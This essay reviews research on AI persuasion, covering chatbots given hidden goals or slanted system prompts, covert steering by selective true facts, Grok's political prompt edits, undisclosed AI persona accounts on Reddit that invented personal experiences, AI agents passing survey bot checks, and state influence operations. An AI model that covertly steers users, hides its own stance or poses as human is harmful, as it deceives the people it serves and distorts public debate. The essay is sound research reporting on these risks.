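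This seems to conflict with the finding that lying more did not persuade more. Perhaps a false theory needs some false evidence, but beyond a certain point more of it adds little. The experiments didn't test this directly. The researchers also recruited the third group separately, and its members were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

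GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. Although its system prompt told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Overall, belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade.

A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote falsehoods. But Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied with the same instructions, so companies were not routinely doing this. GPT-5.2's behaviour is also weak evidence of how later models will behave. An accuracy rule protects people only if whoever controls the model wants accuracy, because an operator who writes the system prompt or runs an altered model can leave the rule out.

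### Misleading with true statements

Conversations in which GPT-4o followed the accuracy rule and made almost no false claims still left people more inclined to believe the theory. In each of the first three experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

The likely explanation is that a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to include. A model arguing that a government hid something can describe real cover-ups and mention a document that really is missing, but leave out the ordinary reason it is missing.

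Economists have worked out how much a persuader can achieve without saying anything false. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

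Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. But the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones.

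| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Result points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When a result points to guilt, the judge works out how likely it is that the defendant is guilty:

*(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5*

A 50% probability of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, although the prosecutor reports every result honestly and the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. If the investigation incriminated even one more innocent person per hundred defendants, the probability of guilt would fall below 50% and the judge would stop convicting.

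The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Acquitting everybody would have given the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70 right verdicts.

The example assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, so the judge isn't deceived. When the judge thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, that is correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, against such a well-informed and rational listener, no other way of communicating would serve the prosecutor better, even one that allowed lying.

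Presenting only selected facts becomes deception when the listener doesn't know how the speaker chose them. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminated innocent people, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminated everybody, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants. Someone using a chatbot with a concealed system prompt is closer to this judge's position, because they see the facts it offers but not the instruction for choosing them.

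The example also depends on the judge having only two options. A small change in belief can turn an acquittal into a conviction, so the prosecutor only needs to move the judge's belief just past the halfway point. Voting for one of two candidates and deciding whether to buy a share are similar choices.

### A hidden goal, with and without manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much an AI model with a hidden goal can influence people without being told to manipulate them. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they had Gemini 3 Pro promote one side of a choice about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In another, they gave it only the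 hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read information cards also slanted towards one side.

The techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. These figures are rough because they were counted by another language model, which was accurate on clear examples but much less accurate on borderline ones.

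The table shows how many of those who at first preferred the other option changed sides, and how many put some of their bonus behind their final choice. The percentages come from the researchers' raw counts.

| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed their preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
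| Gave bonus money to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Spent bonus money on a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, the orders to manipulate made no detectable difference to any outcome, even though the model used the techniques more than three times as often. In finance, they made no clear difference to how many people switched funds or invested their bonus, but they did increase the share who moved substantially further towards a fund they already preferred (49%, against 42% with the hidden goal alone). Health was the only area where they clearly increased the number of people who changed sides.

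In health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences and was worse at strengthening existing ones. This may be because participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on the subject, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. The finance cards were much weaker, which makes the model look better by comparison there.

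In the finance money task, participants received a small extra bonus that they could keep or invest in the plan they had just chosen. They believed that the investment might double, stay the same or lose half its value. Talking to the chatbot made them more willing to invest, whether or not it had been told to manipulate them. But because they were investing in their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured, the result doesn't show how much money the chatbot steered into the fund it was promoting. The money tasks on public policy and health showed no statistically clear effect.

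Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed other groups or cast doubt on institutions. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make those techniques look less effective than they are.

Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a policy position they already held, but more likely to sign a petition or give money.

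## Chatbots that quietly favour one side

In the Google DeepMind experiments, each person talked once to a chatbot with a hidden goal, about a subject the researchers had picked. A company that runs a popular chatbot could give it a hidden goal in every user's conversations. Each user sees only their own conversations, so thousands of people could hear the same argument in the same week without knowing that others had heard it too.

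In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot's adjustable features, such as memory and personality, as dials that change how much weight people give to what the chatbot tells them. They worry that so few people control these dials. Their argument is a reason for concern, but it is mostly theoretical and does not estimate the size of the effect.

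### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X, whatever they had asked. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok's reply gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many of them were deleted.

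xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against its internal policies, and it promised reforms, Newsday (2025) reported.

If the employee meant to change anyone's mind, the attempt failed because it was so obvious. The subject had nothing to do with the questions, and Grok's replies on X are public, so users could compare them. A chatbot that presented carefully selected facts only when users asked about South Africa would have been much harder to catch.

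Later changes to Grok were less crude. In July 2025, xAI told it to assume that some information from the media is biased. Users complained of a tilt to the right, and Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper then put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So xAI could shift Grok's politics, but not precisely. The test didn't measure whether the answers changed any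 user's opinion.

### Chatbots with a party leaning

In experiments, people follow a slanted chatbot even when it favours the other party. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants learned about two obscure policies, one usually popular with liberals and one usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. Most used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the policy was, and about 6% wanted the chatbot's opinion.

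Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to the conservative policy than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot became less favourable to that policy. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, while the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. A chatbot without partisan instructions can therefore shift opinion too, which makes it hard to say what an unslanted answer would look like.

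In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They submitted a first draft, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for participants whose chatbot favoured the opposing side.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
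| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These changes are measured from each person's own first draft. Only four of the eight differ clearly from the changes people made after talking to the neutral chatbot: both education figures, the Democrats' figure for veterans and the Republicans' figure for public safety.

The three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised a fairer society.

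About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their views seemed to shift about as much as those of people who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gives modest protection, and people who notice bias may differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

### Writing assistants that suggest one side

A slant can also reach people through software that suggests how to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made these suggestions favour one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in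 a later survey.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured the tests. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to influence people beyond the effect of reading them.

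Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users chose to reject the words, so they may differ from the rest, but the result suggests that seeing a suggestion can be enough to shift someone's opinion.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of participants who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those of people writing alone did not. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced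 and denied being influenced by them. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, offers an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Someone writing about the death penalty might accept a true point about wrongful convictions and never consider the victims' families. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation fits well with chatbots that favour one side by choosing which true points to present.

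### Advice that leans towards the model's own choice

A model can also favour one side without being told to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 questions with no correct answer, on topics from cancelling student debt to standing up as soon as a plane lands. They first forced each model to pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they either asked it to argue for one side or told it which way a user leaned and asked it to help the user think.

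Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that leaned towards the side the model had picked. The researchers then separated the model's influence from the user's:

*model's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2*

*user's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2*

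Suppose a model's advice scores +3 in favour of its own side when the user already agrees with that side, and +1 when the user doesn't. The model's influence is the average of the two scores, 2, and the user's is half the difference between them, 1, so the model is mostly giving its own side regardless of who asks. A model that agreed fully with everyone would score +4 and −4, so its influence would be 0 and the user's would be 4.

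All six models argued either side at almost full strength when the researchers asked them to. They differed when a user wanted help thinking through public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8 mostly followed the user's leaning. Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of replies.

Across all subjects, when the user disagreed with the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. About 85% of the critical replies didn't mention that the model had a view of its own. Of Claude Sonnet 5's critical replies, 42% mentioned it, while none of Muse Glimmer's did. The slant was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy.

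A common test for political bias asks a model to argue each side and compares the results. All six models would pass this test, yet some steered users who wanted advice. A company could deliberately exploit this gap, but the study doesn't show that any did. The study measured only what models wrote, so it can't show that users followed the advice. It also relied on AI judges and used one English template for each kind of request.

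### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to engage with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot to resemble commercial ones, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option.

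For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to try the chatbot on tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and trust it. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot and 1,422 used one with a secret instruction. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

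The secret instruction concerned universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against whatever view the participant had expressed earlier. It could raise the subject only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the discussion had turned to something like jobs or taxes. A second model checked for remarks that sounded forced and removed them if they came in the last paragraph of a reply.

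The researchers picked basic income because it gave the covert chatbot a good chance of succeeding. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it comes up naturally when people talk about money or AI taking jobs.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
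| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

One open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect narrowly passed the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance, and the lower end of its 95% interval is almost exactly zero. The third row shows the result if one survey question had been a referendum, with neutral answers counted as votes against. On that measure, the covert effect could easily be zero. The effect also did not appear to build up, as the researchers detected no difference in any of the seven weekly surveys.

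The timing of the survey favours the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas someone in the covert group might have last encountered an argument weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, 38% of the effect remained after five weeks. A similar decline here would leave about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

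### Few openings, and little effect when they came

The covert chatbot had trouble reaching people and changing their minds. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and offered economic topics as conversation starters, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

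Chatbots would have had even fewer chances to favour one side on many better-known issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, but immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The low reach explains only part of the weak result. Some mentions of basic income were too hedged to count as arguments. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on everyone else, the average effect on those who heard an argument because of it was:

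*0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 SD*

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase the effect either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but opinions in both groups moved by about the same amount.

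Velez and colleagues' explanation is that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a long exchange full of facts. This agrees with the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims, which a chatbot limited to a sentence or two can't do.

The effect also depends on how recently the chatbot made its remark. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make one in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 SD. People were not randomly assigned to this group, but the pattern suggests that a remark made the day before a vote would have more effect than one made a month before.

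### Users noticed something

The instruction was meant to avoid suspicion but did not entirely succeed. Compared with people using the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated theirs 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more inclined to persuade. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

People's behaviour changed less than what they said. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much. They were paid for their conversations, so the study can't show whether real customers would leave, or whether they would connect a vague sense of bias with politics.

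A bolder approach that used long arguments would be more effective, but it would also make users suspicious, which is a problem for a company that wants to stay hidden. People rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn, yet it still shifted their views considerably.

### How far the result carries

Velez and colleagues conclude that companies can't easily persuade people covertly through ordinary chatbot use, and that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. The design of their own experiment supports this, because it should have made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. They chose a subject on which people are easy to persuade, paid participants to keep talking and steered them towards economic topics. Most voters would be harder to persuade in an election between well-known candidates.

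Other features of the experiment may have led it to understate the effect. It tested one issue and one restrained instruction. The researchers did not slant the web sources the chatbot drew on or train the models to persuade, though such training can make models considerably more effective. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard. They had four weeks to become familiar with the chatbot, while some people have used a commercial one for years.

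A smaller test during the familiarisation month also suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was close to zero by the final survey. This instruction was as hidden as the one on basic income, but its effect was five times as large, presumably because all the participants had a reason to discuss the subject.

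The danger is therefore greatest when users raise the subject themselves, such as by asking which candidate has the better housing plan. The chatbot can then give a long, slanted answer that looks like the help they wanted. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. People who ask about politics also tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. But chatbots have so many conversations that even a small share could include many undecided voters in the days before an election.

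Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close contest. Suppose 40% of voters used the same slanted chatbot and it changed the votes of 1% of them. If those people, 0.4% of all voters, switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would move by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

This calculation may overstate the chatbot's influence, though, because it treats an opinion on basic income as a vote for a candidate and uses the 1 pp estimate even though the true effect may be zero. The experiment also can't rule out a decisive effect, since the interval runs up to 3.7 pp. On this evidence, a quiet instruction is unlikely to swing an ordinary election, but it might tip a very close one.

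### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

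A regulator does not have to prove that a company intended the harm. But the Act's preamble describes the harm mainly as damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and a changed vote doesn't fit easily under any of these. A chatbot that secretly steered savers into its owner's worst fund would be a clearer case, because the savers could show what they had lost. It would be hard to prove that a slant as weak as the one in the eight-week experiment had changed anyone's decision.

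The Act deals separately with AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. It allows them but classes them as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as risk management and human oversight. A system's intended purpose depends largely on what the provider says in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant and keeps its political instructions secret could therefore argue that the category doesn't apply.

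## Fake participants and the appearance of agreement

A slanted chatbot has to persuade its users one at a time, but someone who controls many accounts can change what other people appear to think. If most comments under an article call a new housing rule absurd, readers who know nothing about the rule have some reason to doubt it, and readers who support it have a reason to keep quiet.

Treating other people's views as evidence is usually sensible. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people judge such claims correctly 60% of the time. Each person who independently calls it true multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If five people do so, the odds become:

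*1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = about 7.6 to 1, or an 88% chance that the claim is true*

If one operator runs all five accounts, their agreement is worthless as evidence, but a reader who takes them for five strangers will still arrive at 88%. Because the comments deceive readers about who is speaking, they don't need to contain a good argument or even a false statement that a fact-checker could catch.

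### From copied posts to lasting personas

Before language models, simple bots created fake crowds by posting the same text repeatedly on a fixed schedule, so that a platform's ranking system would treat a topic as popular. This was cheap, but it made the accounts easy to spot, because real strangers rarely post identical text at the same moment. Paid staff could write more varied posts, but they were slow and expensive. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

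In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues argue that AI agents could overcome these limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's replies, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One agent might spend months discussing football in a town's Facebook group before mentioning an election. If someone challenged it, it could answer in character, and other agents could support it in different words.

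### The argument about AI swarms

The argument begins with abilities that researchers have already demonstrated and ends with effects that are still forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models cheaply write propaganda that people find credible and human-sounding | Demonstrated in experiments |
| AI agents with memory can plan and communicate with each other | Demonstrated in research systems |
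| One operator runs thousands of personas that coordinate in real time | Forecast |
| Varied personas escape detectors that look for accounts behaving alike | Forecast, but a reasonable inference from how the detectors work |
| The swarm tests many versions of a message on real users and keeps the best | Forecast |
| People mistake the personas for a real majority and change their views | Forecast |
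| Public debate and trust in elections suffer | Forecast |

The most important step is the sixth, in which Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to plant the same story in separate communities, in each community's own style, and to have its personas like each other's posts. Someone who saw the story in both a left-wing and a right-wing group might conclude that everyone agreed on it. Schroeder and colleagues also say people adjust their opinions to their peers' more than to evidence, but they give no measurement of how far AI personas can exploit this.

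A swarm could do harm without persuading anyone. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist in ways that look spontaneous, and the journalist might stop writing before the platform discovered that one operator was responsible. Some operators might welcome exposure, because people who know that fake accounts are common may stop trusting real ones.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as "conditional claims" and name several things that could limit the damage. Users may move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets. Platforms also have some reason to act because they lose money if people leave, although fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising.

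One of the laboratory results behind the argument comes from the *Science* study on conspiracy theories that now carries an expression of concern. The study tested open conversations with a chatbot, not exposure to many personas that seem to agree.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known field test of AI personas on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers used accounts that posted comments written by language models, and did not tell the forum's members.

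Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments, posted by 33 accounts and released by moderators after the experiment became public. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model ranked them, and an account posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. Some replies used no information about the poster. Others used a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o that the experimenters had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The experimenters instructed at least some of the models to disregard ethical concerns.

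The accounts often invented personal experiences to support their arguments. In a comment arguing against leaving politics to intellectuals, one account falsely claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the poster | 93% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
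| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 73% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 65% |
| Referring to the identity of the poster or of a group | 46% |
| Using a vivid case as evidence of how common something is | 44% |
| Claiming an identity or background of its own | 43% |
| Dismissing evidence against its position | 24% |
| Claiming formal credentials | 4% |

The heavy use of outside sources fits the earlier finding that models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Jaidka and Ahmed describe confirmation bias, listed in the table as the dismissal of contrary evidence, as especially common, but four other biases appeared more often in their own count. They also say that the accounts claimed authority far more often than people on the forum do. That is plausible, but the figures for people come from other studies, not from the same discussions. A language model did the labelling,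 and two people agreed with about 95% of its bias labels in a sample of 400. The researchers had also used that sample to improve the model's instructions, so its accuracy on the rest may be lower.

The posting had finished by the time the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, although the experiment is often described as halted. What the backlash stopped was the study's publication. After the moderators told members on 26 April, people objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, profiled them and invented identities, including some linked to trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts lost access, the preprint was taken down and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

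The evidence that the accounts persuaded people consists of their deltas, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 per account. These figures need care for several reasons:

- People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked others to challenge their views, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people.
- A delta is a public gesture made soon after reading a reply. A poster may award one for a good point and hold the same opinion a week later.
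- Some of the posters may have been bots themselves, as forum members pointed out.
- The released data doesn't show which model or method produced each comment, so outsiders can't use it to check whether profiling people helped.

The experiment also didn't test fake agreement. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, about one per discussion, so the accounts almost always argued alone. The experiment shows that AI personas can take part in a busy community for months and earn its marks of approval, but not what happens when twenty of them take the same side.

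### AI answers in opinion polls

An operator can also fake public opinion in the surveys that measure it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes building an AI agent that answers online surveys as a consistent, human-seeming respondent. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks of the kind surveys normally use to catch bots and careless people, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that the survey company CloudResearch and others have also found that AI agents pass ordinary attention checks about as well as typical participants do.

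Changing the leader in a close poll takes very few false answers. If every false answer goes to the candidate who is behind, the lead changes hands when:

*false answers added > genuine respondents × lead*

Suppose 1,500 people answer a poll and candidate A leads by one percentage point, or 15 people. Sixteen false answers for candidate B would put B ahead. If A led by three points, it would take 46.

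A one-point lead means little in a poll of this size, because the margin of error on the lead is about five points, but news reports often mention only who is ahead. To turn A's one-point lead into a four-point lead for B, an operator would need about 78 false answers, or 5% of the final sample. The number could be smaller if the agents claimed to belong to groups that rarely answer surveys, because pollsters give those answers extra weight.

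These calculations assume that the agents can get into the poll, which is the main point of dispute. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing a survey after a person has supplied the link is much easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific keep a long-term record of each participant, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. Westwood's study didn't test whether an agent could get past these checks, and he has not released the code that would let others try. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in defending panels, but their distinction is sound. A poll that anyone can join through a public link has far fewer defences.

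Some apparent bots are people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one investigation traced bot-like answers to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Such people add errors but have no reason to favour a candidate, whereas an operator with a political aim would introduce errors that all favour the same side.

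A false poll can influence debate because people treat it as a measurement rather than another opinion. The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* points out that polls affect campaign strategy, news coverage and people's ideas of what others believe. A candidate who seems to be gaining may attract donors, while one who seems hopeless may lose supporters who don't want to waste their votes. The effect would be hard to sustain in a major race, because other pollsters would get different results, but a local race or a little-known issue may have only one poll.

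### GoLaxy

The most detailed public description of an AI persona system comes from 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University studied the documents, and The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) brought them to wider attention. According to Lawfare, they describe a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and creates personas to influence them. The Record reports that some personas were designed for a single target. Older political targeting sorted people into broad types, such as retirees in Florida.

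It is less clear what GoLaxy did with the system. The documents refer to operations around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024, and Vanderbilt University (2025) says the company "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in both places. According to Defense One (2025), GoLaxy has worked with senior figures in Chinese intelligence, the Communist Party and the military, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. The researchers also say the effect of such operations is very hard to measure. Companies have reason to exaggerate when they describe their own products, so the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of how many people it persuaded.

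### Operations that OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's threat reports are more useful on this point because they match text from ChatGPT to social media posts and record how people responded. The table draws on OpenAI (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

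| Operation | What the accounts did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, Iran | Posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military strength | 150 to 350 views per typical post, with no likes, shares or comments |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Fewer than ten engagements on a typical Facebook post |
| "No Bell", probably Russia | Ran Facebook pages posing as African news outlets | About 3,000 followers for one page, almost none for three others |
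| "Fish Food", probably Russia | Supplied posts to a pro-Russian network and to accounts with no visible link to it | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
| Two campaigns, China | Criticised American data centres, technology policy and tariffs, sometimes while posing as Americans | Little or none for most posts |
| Comments in English and Persian, Iran | Posted batches of comments on politics | Relatively few likes, views or replies |

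The "Fish Food" results are the most informative because posts from the same batch of AI-written text received very different amounts of attention. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

The operators of "Trolling Stone" came close to faking a whole debate. They used ChatGPT to write articles about the case and then comments beneath them, so that the articles seemed to have readers. Under their instructions, each fake account was to post 20 times a day. OpenAI thought the activity was designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it. That appearance may have suited a contractor whose client paid for visible activity, and one of the participants did work for hire.

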